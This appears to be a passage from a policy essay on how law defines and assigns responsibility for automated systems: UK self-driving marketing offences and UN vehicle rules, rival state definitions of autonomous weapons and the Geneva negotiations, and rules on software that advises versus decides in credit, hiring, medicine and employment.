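Part 4 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates two marketing offences, one of which reserves certain words for authorised vehicles. Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self-driving vehicles in the UK* (2026) lists eight, including "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and "drive itself". A company may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because "autonomous" and "automated" are restricted only when they describe the whole vehicle's capabilities.

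The other, broader offence covers any commercial communication likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. "Robotaxi" and "AI driver" are not on the list, but using them could fall under this offence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*. Either offence can bring up to two years in prison, and a director who consented to it or let it happen through neglect is guilty too.

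Unlike the California DMV in its case against Tesla, British prosecutors will not need to show that a car cannot drive itself, because courts must assume this of any unauthorised vehicle. The list of reserved words also makes disclaimers less useful, because a company that sold an unauthorised car as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would be using a reserved word even if no buyer misunderstood the name. Tesla has already changed the name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe (Salisbury, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*).

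### What the UN rules add

Britain, Germany and more than fifty other countries use UN regulations to approve vehicles. Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for the driving, so the system never has to hand the driving back. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems such as Drive Pilot, which do all the driving and must issue a "transition demand" to return it to the driver. The driver has at least ten seconds to respond, and if they don't, the car must bring itself to a stop.

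Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021 for cars and vans. Later amendments extended it to lorries and buses, raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour and allowed lane changes. Tesla is instead using Regulation 171. Salisbury links the new European name of Tesla's system to a revised version of that regulation that could help the system win approval in the EU and Britain.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation on automated driving systems in general, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Regulation 157 sets detailed requirements for one function, whereas the new regulation requires a maker to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence,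 that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The maker must also show that it manages safety properly, and the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations and governs motor sport, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning rather than "definitive validation of this technology".

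UN approval does not settle who is responsible for a crash. The Law Commissions noted that Regulation 157, for example, leaves each country to decide the civil and criminal consequences. In Britain, a car needs type approval, which will draw on the UN rules, and then separate authorisation as self-driving.

### Is ten seconds enough?

At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 310 metres in the ten seconds a user has to put aside a film, understand the traffic and take the wheel. A government-commissioned literature review found no accepted figure, though some researchers considered ten seconds adequate. Bryan Reimer of MIT told the Law Commissions that the time should depend on what users are allowed to do while the car drives. Others doubted that anybody could safely take over a moving car without a much longer warning, partly because people who rarely drive lose the skill.

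The commissions chose not to fix the length of the period in the statute. Under the Act, the government must set requirements that give the user enough time to prepare and take control, and the commissions expected each company to justify its own figure with evidence. If the user does not respond by the end of the period, the car stops as a second safeguard. Many respondents argued that stopping in lane was not enough, and that a car should count as self-driving only if it could get itself out of traffic. The commissions considered that unrealistic, because some British motorways use every lane for traffic and even a human driver may have nowhere to pull over.

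Leaving the length of the period open is sensible while the research is so uncertain. But criminal responsibility moves to the user when the period ends, and nobody has yet shown how long a typical user needs. The Department for Transport asked for evidence between December 2025 and March 2026, including on whether to set a minimum. Britain cannot take a figure from the draft UN regulation, which left the manufacturer to justify the period.

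### An authorisation system that nobody has used

Britain has not yet authorised a car under the 2024 Act. The government cannot do so until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the government published a draft only in June 2026. The draft holds cars to the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". Its ten principles include obeying traffic laws and responding to hazards, but they do not cover handovers, which the government plans to deal with elsewhere.

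The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation on the draft, reports that some people called the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk, while others had worried in an earlier consultation that the cars could not meet it. The government replied that careful and competent drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It cited research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but acknowledged that these results came from one company and American roads.

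A more difficult objection is that "careful and competent" is hard to measure. The government considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but rejected it because British pilot schemes will be too small to produce statistically reliable results for some time. Officials have instead adapted the framework that driving examiners use. That should identify a car that handles junctions badly, but a test drive is unlikely to reveal a fault that causes one serious crash in several million miles, so monitoring after authorisation will have to find such faults.

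The trade body ITS UK supported the draft, calling it a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September. The junior transport minister Lightwood said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the principles would go to Parliament in 2027. As of June, the government had yet to consult on the details of the authorisation process.

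As of December 2026, the restrictions on the reserved words are due to become law first, on 7 January 2027, unless Parliament objects. The government expects the global UN regulation to take effect early in 2027. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) puts full implementation of the 2024 Act, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. For most of that year, therefore, carmakers may face prosecution for calling a car self-driving before the government can authorise one under the 2024 Act. The only exception is for vehicles the government lists as self-driving under the 2018 Act.

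## Autonomous weapons: rival definitions among states

The governments that define autonomous weapons also buy and use them, so each has a reason to prefer wording that doesn't restrict its own arsenal. This conflict is weaker for self-driving cars, where a government such as Britain's is mostly regulating other people's products. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed definition of "lethal autonomous weapon systems" in international use.

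### Four definitions

The American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy dating from 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the change, but the new glossary still defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" seems to make no difference.

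The Pentagon classes a weapon as autonomous even if someone is watching it and can override it, and calls such a weapon "operator-supervised". The EU's drone rules, by contrast, treat a flight as autonomous only if the pilot cannot intervene.

Semi-autonomous weapons are intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities.

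Britain's Ministry of Defence used to define "autonomous" much more narrowly, reserving the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It considered a system programmed to follow a set of rules only "automated", as Army Technology explained.

China proposed five characteristics in a working paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes in it or controls it at any point in its task.
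- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

A weapon apparently needs all five to qualify.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a functional definition close to the American one. It covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's 2021 position paper explains that a person launches or activates such a weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is, and the ICRC regards even mines as rudimentary autonomous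 weapons.

### Three weapons under each definition

The definitions give different results for three kinds of weapon that armed forces already have:

| Weapon | United States | Britain (former wording) | China (2018) | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's close-in defence gun, in automatic mode | Inside, as operator-supervised | Outside, because it follows programmed rules | Outside, because the crew can stop it and it does not learn | Inside |
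| A loitering munition sent to hunt for enemy radars | Inside, because no operator chose the particular radar | Outside, because it only matches signals | Outside, because it attacks only radars and does not learn | Inside |
| A drone that loses its link after an operator has picked the target | Outside, as semi-autonomous | Outside, because it only carries out a set attack | Outside, because it attacks only the chosen target and does not learn | Outside on the usual reading, because a person chose the target |

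A missile can reach a ship within seconds of appearing on radar, so in automatic mode the gun detects the missile, aims and fires without waiting for an order. The United States classes the gun as autonomous but exempts it from the senior review because it is supervised, defends a ship with people aboard and fires at objects rather than people. Because of this exemption, the broad category does little harm here. Schuett made a similar argument about the EU's draft definition of AI.

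The Israeli Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is an example of the second weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, calls it "arguably" autonomous under the American definition. The classification depends partly on how a unit uses the weapon. Under the directive, a homing weapon is semi-autonomous if the unit fires it at one known radar and uses tactics that make it likely that no other radar will be in range when the seeker switches on. The same weapon is autonomous if the unit sends it to attack any hostile radar in an area, because that is a class of target and nobody has selected a specific radar within it.

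The third weapon is the hardest for an outside observer to classify. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing contact with the operator, which the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do. But a drone that finds a different target while out of contact is autonomous under both the American and the ICRC definitions. Before 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they could not do this. The 2023 directive appears to have dropped that rule, although a drone intended to behave this way would now need senior approval as an autonomous weapon.

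A 2021 UN report on Libya described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that may have attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator performs the strikes. Under the American definition, the classification depends on whether a person chose each target before the link went down, which is hard to establish afterwards.

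The directive's definitions also overlap, because it defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do but a semi-autonomous one by what it is "intended" to do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If so, the Altius is semi-autonomous because of its settings and operating procedures, much as Tesla's system in California is Level 2 because Tesla requires a driver to watch. Commanders must go through the approval process before removing the operator's decision, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

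### Supporting a ban that costs nothing

The British and Chinese definitions both exclude all three weapons. Critics argue that such demanding definitions appeal to states because they let a state condemn autonomous weapons, or even support a ban on them, without giving anything up.

The argument fits China best. In the same month as its working paper, China told the Geneva meeting that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It had bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s, and its criteria would not have covered them. The criteria described a weapon that attacks regardless of the target and cannot be stopped, which few armies would want. A ban based on these criteria would also have added little to existing law, which already forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military target.

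Britain did not support a ban, but its definition made it easy for the government to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the definition "clearly out of step" with those used elsewhere and asked the government to bring it into line within eight months. The committee also thought that the definition hampered efforts to agree on an international one. *Lords AI committee*, a response by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, quotes the committee's warning that unclear language could lead to an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry".

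Article 36 warned that Britain might acquire weapons that chose and attacked targets without acceptable human control, while truthfully saying that none of them met its definition. This criticism does not assume bad faith, since many engineers make the ministry's distinction between "automated" and "autonomous". But the distinction was a poor basis for a promise about weapons because it depended on how sophisticated the machine was rather than on what a person still decided.

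The government refused to change the wording in 2018 and later stopped using it, without adopting a replacement. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* quotes a second Lords committee's view that the lack of an operational definition was a challenge to making "meaningful policy". In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Earl Attlee said he was relaxed about having no definition, because one might exclude developments that nobody had anticipated. Noam Lubell, a law professor, told the committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that principles should apply to whatever systems the armed forces use, "regardless of how we define them". His view is close to Casey and Lemley's advice to regulate verbs, but a ban or a senior review still needs a defined category.

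The main objection to the broad American and ICRC definitions is that they cover defensive weapons that navies and air-defence units have relied on for decades. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the history to SAGE, an American air-defence network of the late 1950s that tracked targets automatically and showed operators which defences could reach them. Later American weapons automated the whole engagement. A treaty that banned every weapon covered by these definitions would leave ships without their last defence against missiles.

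That objection would be strong against a total ban, but the ICRC wants states to prohibit only weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. It wants the rest restricted by type of target, duration and area. The Pentagon also keeps a broad definition and exempts defensive uses. The objection therefore seems to support different duties for different weapons, not a narrow definition.

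In 2023 the United States widened its exemption from senior review for defensive weapons. The exemption had covered weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles, ships and aircraft, and it now also covers weapons that defend uncrewed ones. An uncrewed boat deployed off an enemy coast could carry a gun that fires by itself at approaching drones, and the gun would not need senior review as long as an operator supervised it.

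### What commanders and operators answer for

None of the four definitions establishes who is liable for an unlawful attack. A commander can be guilty of a war crime committed by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. But this doctrine, like an employer's vicarious liability, depends on a person having committed the wrong. When the weapon selected the target, a prosecutor has to examine the decisions of the people involved.

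The American categories help somewhat in identifying the human decision behind an attack. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon chose the target and can be asked why, whereas the human decision with an autonomous weapon was to activate it at a particular place and time. Under the directive, everyone who authorises, directs or operates either kind must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require anyone to control the weapon continuously. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is useful to weapons designers but gives courts little basis for judging a commander's conduct.

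Just Security describes a case in which it is unclear how to apply even the semi-autonomous category. A commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on that formation, but the drones must now search the area and work out which tanks belonged to it. If they hit an unlawful target, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible. The Pentagon could reduce the doubt by stating how long, and over how large an area, a group of targets still counts as the same group.

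The ICRC's proposed limits address the same problem for autonomous weapons. If a weapon may search only for radars, within a few square kilometres and for an hour, a commander can find out beforehand what else is in the area, so it is reasonable to hold the commander responsible for that assessment. If the weapon could roam for days, the assessment would be close to a guess.

China's definition gives the off switch far too much importance. It excludes any weapon that someone can turn off, even one that chooses every target itself. The person at the switch might then take the blame for an attack that was over before anyone could react, which is what Elish called a "moral crumple zone".

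Under the old British wording, every existing weapon was a tool, and its user was responsible in the ordinary way. This wording was clear, but it placed no extra duty on the ministry to ensure that users could understand and control their weapons. Britain now states its position as "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility".

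All four definitions are about weapons, but commanders may increasingly depend on separate software to recommend or assign targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the American definition should cover this software as well as the drone or missile it directs. The Pentagon had an opportunity to make this change in 2026, when a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by early December.

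### The negotiations in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine.

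In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft the elements of an "instrument" without deciding what kind it would be. The group's draft of November 2024 gave a working definition of an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without a human user intervening. This is much closer to the American and ICRC definitions than to the others. It does not require the weapon to understand intent, learn or be impossible to stop.

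Several of its terms are contentious. The talks have always been about "lethal" weapons, but some states and the ICRC would leave that word out because a weapon that wounds people or destroys vehicles raises much the same problems. The words "and/or" could determine whether the definition covers the drone that loses its link. That drone has to recognise, by itself, a target its operator selected earlier. The definition might cover it if identifying and engaging a target is enough, but not if the drone must also select the target.

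States also disagree about what role the rules should require people to play. Many want "meaningful human control", while the United States has long preferred "judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. Even if every state accepted the same definition of an autonomous weapon, a rule requiring control could prohibit weapons that a rule requiring judgment would allow.

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the parties had to decide what to do next. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already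 covered these weapons. JURIST attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia blocked the negotiations.

On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. The expert group will develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether to make it legally binding only after it is drafted. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

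The compromise kept the talks going, but it will make the definition harder to agree on. A state can accept a broad category more easily if it knows that only voluntary norms will follow, or that a binding ban will cover only part of the category. Until states know what rules will follow, a cautious government with weapons to protect will argue for a narrow definition.

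## Software that advises and software that decides

Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if a person picks the target. Lawmakers have often treated software that assesses borrowers, job applicants and patients in a similar way, with strict duties if the software makes the decision and lighter duties or none if it advises a person who decides. An organisation can therefore avoid the strict duties by giving an employee the final decision. Outsiders usually cannot see whether that employee considers each case or just clicks "accept".

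### Europe's limit on "solely" automated decisions

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. A company may still automate the decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it.

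In guidance they adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change a decision for it to fall outside Article 22. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a lender escape the article by having a clerk approve every refusal.

A Dutch case against Uber shows how hard it can be to check whether software advises or decides. Several drivers sued after Uber removed them from its app for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that employees on a risk team made the decisions. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber held most of the evidence about what happened inside the company.

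### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different way around Article 22 on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells banks and other businesses scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it cited trade secrecy and gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it had not decided anything, because the bank had refused the loan.

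If the court had agreed, nobody would have owed her a full explanation. The bank could have said that an employee made the decision, and it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but it would have been outside Article 22. The court closed this gap by treating the calculation of the score as the decision, at least where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A computer makes the calculation without human help, so the decision is "solely" automated even if a bank employee later signs the refusal letter.

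The court did not define "draws strongly", and did not need to, because the referring German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A bank that refuses 70% of applicants with poor scores and lends to the rest after an interview would be harder to classify. SCHUFA's duties also now depend on what its customers do with the score, which it may not be able to observe. After the ruling, the agency said that most of its customers had told it the score was important but not usually decisive. Those customers had an obvious reason to say so, though it may be true of many of them.

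The ruling exposes credit agencies to GDPR fines, which for breaches of Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2025 the same court further strengthened applicants' rights in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of her score. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data, and that a court or regulator must weigh any claim of trade secrecy.

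Legislators have since moved to loosen these rules while keeping the word "solely". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to take effect. Britain, which had kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, replaced its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and generally permits such decisions, with safeguards, unless they use sensitive data such as health records.

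### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* uses broader wording. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion, so an employer that only takes advice from software could be covered. A covered employer must have an independent auditor check the tool each year for bias by race and sex, and must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

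The same department had to write the detailed rules, and it narrowed the phrase considerably. Under NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the software's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's conclusion.

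The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called a draft of this rule "unjustifiably narrower" than the statute, since software can help substantially without being the most important factor (CDT, 2022). The draft still covered employers that used the output to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The final rule dropped "modify", so it may not cover a score that moves a candidate from fourth place to second.

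Suppose two companies buy the same program that scores job interviews. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, and the interviewer's opinion and a work sample 30% each. The second gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each. Only the first needs an audit, although a biased score would harm applicants at both. The second company might have chosen its weights for good reasons or to avoid the audit, and an applicant could not tell which.

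The city's lawmakers also put the duties on employers instead of the software companies, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. This makes sense for a test that depends on how an employer uses the tool. But it means the employer decides whether the law covers it, and often pays for an audit of a program it did not build and cannot inspect.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices that the law requires. They searched as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

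The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but the study could not show how many of those employers were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use hiring software, or might give its output too little weight to be covered. It might be covered but still looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit where a student could not find it in half an hour. It might also be ignoring the law. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count only the employers that had complied, because they did not know how many others the law covered.

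They also asked the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. Some companies stated publicly that they did not rely "solely" on software. That might matter under the GDPR, but it does not exempt a company from the New York law, which also applies when the software's output is given the most weight.

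The published audits look suspiciously good. American regulators commonly use a "four-fifths" rule of thumb to look for discrimination in hiring. If software advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 0.7 of the men's, and a ratio below 0.8 would suggest a problem. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that the researchers found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

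The city law requires an employer to publish a tool's results, but does not require the tool to pass the four-fifths test. An employer with bad results must therefore choose between breaking the city law and publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use in a discrimination suit. The city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a large discrimination suit could cost much more. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarises the study, repeats the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may advise employers to stay silent. The study's sample was unrepresentative because it consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices sent only to applicants. But those limits would not explain why the published results were so favourable.

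### The state audit of the city's enforcement

New York City's regulator could have found out things that students could not, but it mostly did not try. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software. They found that 75% of the calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

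Those 17 potential violations do not resolve the uncertainty about employers that published no audit. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The problems concerned matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Because the city had been checking companies that came forward, an employer that decided the law did not cover it had little reason to expect an inquiry.

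The researchers at Cornell had read the law as giving the city no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller found that officials could look for violations themselves and rarely did. The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. That is weak reassurance, because most complaints were not reaching the department. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to look for employers that might be breaking the law, or to study why so few people complained.

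A demonstration would show investigators what score the program gives an applicant. To find out whether the law covers the employer, they would also need to learn how much the score counted in the final choice, by examining hiring records and questioning the people who made it.

### Medical software that a clinician can check

American medical law offers a different test. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software for clinicians is not a medical device and so does not need to go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must support or give recommendations to a health professional and let that person "independently review the basis" for them, so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. Software that analyses medical images, or signals such as a heart trace, does not qualify.

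The test depends on whether the maker designed the software so that a clinician can check its reasoning, not on whether a particular doctor does. A company can therefore work out its legal position before it sells the program, and a hurried doctor cannot turn the program into a medical device by accepting every suggestion. The weakness is that people who can review a recommendation often don't, as the experiments with automated cars suggest.

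The FDA interpreted the exemption strictly in guidance published in September 2022. It wanted makers to explain in plain language the program's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. It excluded software that gives a risk score for a specific disease, or a single specific instruction instead of a set of options. It also excluded software for urgent decisions, because a clinician would not have time to review the reasoning and might trust the software without checking it.

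Two of the FDA's examples show which software counts as a device. A program that warns a doctor that a new prescription conflicts with a patient's other drugs can be exempt if it bases the warning on drug labels or published research that the doctor can look up. A program is a device if it analyses a patient's records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sounds an alarm. The FDA authorised one such product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024.

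In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance to relax the rule on single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that recommends just that option, provided the software meets the other conditions. The correction is sensible because the earlier reading gave makers a reason to add inferior options to a list. But the FDA made it by declining to enforce the law, much as the FAA once left model aircraft alone while maintaining that they were aircraft. The FDA could reverse this policy without any change in the statute.

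The exemption determines only the maker's obligations to the FDA, but it can affect both sides' arguments about who pays an injured patient.

| | Exempt software, such as the drug warning | Medical device, such as the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Will find it hard to blame the software for a mistake that its stated reasons would have revealed | Can point to FDA review as a reason for trusting the alarm, but must still act as a reasonably careful clinician would |
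| Maker | Can argue that it gave the clinician the means to catch the mistake, but has no FDA review to show a jury | Has reporting and quality duties to the FDA, and in some cases a defence against state lawsuits |

That last defence is narrow. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims, but most AI devices reach the market by easier routes. Exempt software has no such protection. American courts also disagree about whether software is a "product" under product liability law.

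A hospital can also use a program in a way its maker did not intend. If staff rely on a reference tool to decide which emergency patients to see first, they take on much of the blame for a mistake, because the maker designed it for someone with time to read the reasons. The maker could still be liable if it encouraged that use or should have foreseen it. The Key Largo jury was allowed to consider this kind of liability for Autopilot.

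All of this assumes clinicians are free to disagree with the software, which may not be true if their employer expects them to follow it. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a measure to ensure licensed providers can use their own professional judgement when using AI tools. Such a measure makes it fairer to hold them responsible for the result.

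### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, which brings the word "solely" into American employment law. From 1 July 2027, an employer in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI's effect on employment in California* reported that Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, argued that people have "understanding and compassion" and can see that a worker is productive despite missing certain targets. Supporters cited a 2025 survey by the company ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. If those figures are roughly right, a ban on sole reliance would not affect most uses of the software.

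The legislature therefore added a second category. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), has different consequences depending on how much the employer relies on the system:

| The employer's reliance on the output | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Sole | Not allowed |
| Primary | Have a person corroborate the decision, notify the employee in writing, and describe the employee's data on request |
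| Less than primary | None of these duties, but the employer may have to prove that its reliance was not primary |

The human review is less demanding than it first appears. The reviewer must corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", which may include a supervisor's evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

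Because of the word "or", the reviewer apparently needs to look only at the system's own data. For example, a warehouse program might recommend dismissing a worker for packing too few boxes. A manager could then open the scanner records, see the same low number and confirm the decision. If the scanner was faulty, the records would be wrong in the same way as the recommendation. Talking to the supervisor might reveal the fault, and McNerney described this sort of review, but the text does not clearly require it.

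According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an earlier version of the bill, as it stood in June, would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". The employment law firm CDF Labor Law, in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), told employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, files, work product and interviews. That is good advice for an employer that wants to avoid a dispute, but the statute only lists these as things a reviewer may use.

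The state's privacy agency sets a stricter standard for human review. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply when a company makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. SB 947 does not mention the reviewer's knowledge or authority. But a company with a qualified reviewer is outside the agency's rules on automated decisions, while SB 947 still requires it to notify the employee if it relied primarily on the software.

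### The employers' objection

Business groups objected more to the definitions than to human review. SB 947 covers any computational process, derived from statistics or AI, that produces a simplified output, is used to "assist or replace" human judgement and "materially impacts" people. The Business Software Alliance (2026), the software industry's trade group, argued in August that this could cover conventional analytics that only inform a manager, and that "materially impacts" is undefined. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, had complained about the same wording in SB 7, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce also criticised "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

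The complaint about breadth was stronger against SB 7, which would have made employers give notice of even harmless tools. SB 947 requires review and notice only when an employer relies primarily on a system's output to discipline or dismiss someone. The few rules that apply to every covered system forbid practices such as inferring an employee's race or religion, or punishing people for using their legal rights, so a manager who consults an ordinary sales chart is unlikely to break them.

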